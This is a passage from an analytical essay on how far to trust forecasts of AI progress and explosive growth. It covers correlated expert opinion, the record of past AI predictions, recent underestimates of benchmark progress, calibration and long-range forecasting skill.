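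For example, suppose two people both expect 3.5% growth under rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only about half a percentage point. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance and still expect 2.3% growth without it, but one expects 3.5% growth with it and the other expects 30%. Their forecasts differ by 3.7 points, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

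The differences between the groups were small compared with those within them. Economists disagreed with one another more than the average economist disagreed with the average AI expert. This sample does not fit the familiar picture of cautious economists arguing with excited technologists.

In the institute's monthly panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecast would still be quite uncertain even if the experts resolved all their differences.

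### How much agreement counts for

When 80% is the median answer of hundreds of experts, it is tempting to treat it as hundreds of pieces of evidence. But the experts use the same models, see the same benchmark results and read one another's forecasts. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their combined opinion is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the panel's 339 experts are worth about five independent ones. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey are also worth about five, so asking more people barely helps.

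80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all five had brought their AGI dates forward in recent years. They were probably all reacting to the same rapid improvement in language models, which the time horizons already measure, so the shared shift is weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. 80,000 Hours considers none of the forecasts especially reliable and concludes that they neither establish nor rule out AGI in the near future.

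The surveys add little to the probability of the capability version. The panel's 80% for 2100 is close to the 72–79% estimated from the trends and METR's findings, but most of the experts had been looking at the same trends, so their answer is more useful as a check on that calculation than as new evidence.

These forecasts are more informative about the growth version, where the trends are weak evidence and judgement about how economies work matters more. They still deserve limited weight, because people who have only ever seen ordinary growth would probably predict it whether or not explosive growth was coming. Suppose there is an 80% chance that experts would forecast growth of around 4% under rapid progress if explosive growth were coming this century, and a 95% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, which lowers the estimate for the growth version from 28–35% to about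 25–31%.

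## How earlier AI forecasts have turned out

How much to trust these experts depends partly on how accurate earlier AI forecasts were, and the oldest ones were inaccurate. In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would pass as human about 30% of the time in a short test. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century was not built either. In 2011, J. Storrs Hall predicted that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

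Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates that suit them. In 1993, Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers tended to predict it would happen around their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict such technologies for the end of their own lifetimes.

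Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 95 predicted dates for human-level AI to test whether forecasters tend to expect it near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the dates, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The dates therefore don't cluster at the end of life, though people may still prefer dates within their lifetimes.

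The 95 predictions gave more support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of these, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. But if AI always seemed twenty years away, the predicted date would get a year later every year. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for AI that can do every task instead became 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023.

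The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, they counted the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner to begin with.

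### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked his own forecasts and other people's against the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports these results, among others:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
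| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
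| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The size of the forecasting error is uncertain, because the benchmark's problems change and, according to a reader, the hard set had only 15 problems at the time. One more correct answer adds almost 7 percentage points, which may be why the institute and Todd give such different scores for about the same time.

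Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% may expect 6% next, but if the score keeps doubling, the next values are 8% and 16%. Most of the forecasts in the table depend on whether the faster trend would last, so there are far fewer independent mistakes than there seem to be.

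A longer record from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament points the same way. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
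| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four outcomes followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a ratio of 3 or 4 is more reasonable. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

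But Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates that researchers had given in 2016 for 32 AI milestones, and judged them "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, but too low on computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on fixing software bugs.

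These forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Mathematics arrives 28 years early

Researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, was solved two months later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found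 the proof by working with Claude.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day after it was published, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct and proves the right statement.

A median forecast of 2054 is consistent with some chance of the event happening in 2026. Someone who gave it an even chance by 2054, and the same chance every year, would have given it about a 4.5% chance of happening within the first two years. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

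The kind of mistake forecasters made matters more than how many years they were off by. Armstrong and Sotala held that people can forecast progress fairly well when it depends on steady work but not when it depends on new insight, and they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight. Todd likewise expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small, which removes one common reason for doubting the capability version of the claim. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof.

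### Forecasts that were too fast

Some prominent predictions have failed by promising too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest" ones and had settled five by August. Only the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
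- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The ledger's hit rate of one in five does not necessarily contradict Todd's favourable view of company leaders. The ledger covers the boldest claims and counts a forecast as a miss whether it comes true a year late or never, whereas Todd measured how late the events were. Forecasts that always came true a year late would score terribly on the ledger but still be a useful guide to what is coming.

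The scenario *AI 2027* is a better test because it contains many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue was higher than predicted, with Anthropic earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest AI company in September 2026.

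The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends partly on how they averaged it. In the February grading, the mean was 75% across individual predictions and about 65% across categories. They also had to choose between two curves for the time horizon, because the graph they first published contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace of one curve and 66% of the pace of the other.

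If progress continued at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the events it describes for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But the scenario is best known for its intelligence explosion in 2027, and a good score on its 2025 and 2026 predictions doesn't test that part.

Forecasters can also be too optimistic about technology in general. In the 2022 tournament, the more cautious group's median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both technologies need factories and equipment, as would much of the growth version of the singularity.

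### Judging forecasts of a single event

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Many people are not well calibrated. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people questions about AI and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could contain it.

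Todd counts three formal forecasts that fell within his stated ranges and two that missed. Five forecasts are too few to show whether he is overconfident. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

A singularity would happen at most once, so forecasts of it can't be checked against a frequency. Even the outcome would do little to show which of two people on either side of even odds had the better forecast. If one gives a singularity a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, the outcome will favour one of them by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Forecasts that differ by a larger factor are easier to judge, but sometimes only if the unlikely event happens. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI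 exists. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, but if he doesn't, it will be only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour.

So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has not helped show whose long-range views to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later.

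Evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over decades is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. Experts can therefore have some skill at long-range forecasting, at least when they understand what drives the outcome.

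But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects and required a base rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years. Two growth revolutions in 10,000 years give a base rate of about 0.5% per 25 years, so explosive growth would not have qualified. They also warn that their samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

Recalculating the results with different historical events shows that one large event can change who looks like a good forecaster. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

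Tetlock and colleagues also discuss people's tendency to underestimate how quickly small yearly risks add up. Some people treat a 1% chance each year as about 1% for a whole century, so a low probability in a forecast for 2100 may partly reflect this error.

AI may eventually help people forecast AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to unusual ones, including conditional forecasts.

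### From benchmarks to transformation

People who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks may not be underestimating how much AI will change the world. Todd expected near-perfect scores on FrontierMath a little over five years after his forecast, and AI came close in just over one. If experts were wrong by the same factor about AGI, their median forecast of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, would become about 2031.

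That calculation assumes the same error on every question, but the errors were smaller on questions less closely tied to test performance. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. They only somewhat underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI's help, and most correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Epoch AI's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Altman's about agents also failed because AI's abilities did not lead to the use they predicted.

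The accurate GDP forecasts are not strong evidence against a later transformation. In 2025, Todd saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030 but still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

Revenue is the most informative exception, because it measures what customers will pay. The $100 billion annual rate of July 2026 equals only about 0.3% of US output. If it tripled every year, which is slower than AI companies' revenue grew in 2025, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, or about 9% of today's US output. Some of that would come from abroad or replace other spending, but AI would by then be clearly visible in economic statistics. The trend may not continue, however. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

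For the capability version of the claim, the record of earlier forecasts is a reason to give the trends more weight than the expert panel's estimate of a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. But it isn't a reason to adjust the probability a second time, because the benchmark scores that surprised forecasters are largely the same evidence as the trends.

The tournament's AI experts, whose AI forecasts were more accurate, gave only a 25% chance to a single year of 15% growth by 2100, so even trusting them completely wouldn't make the growth version more likely than not. Dismissing all the growth surveys as worthless would cancel the small reduction made for them, but that would only return the estimate from 25–31% to its earlier 28–35%.
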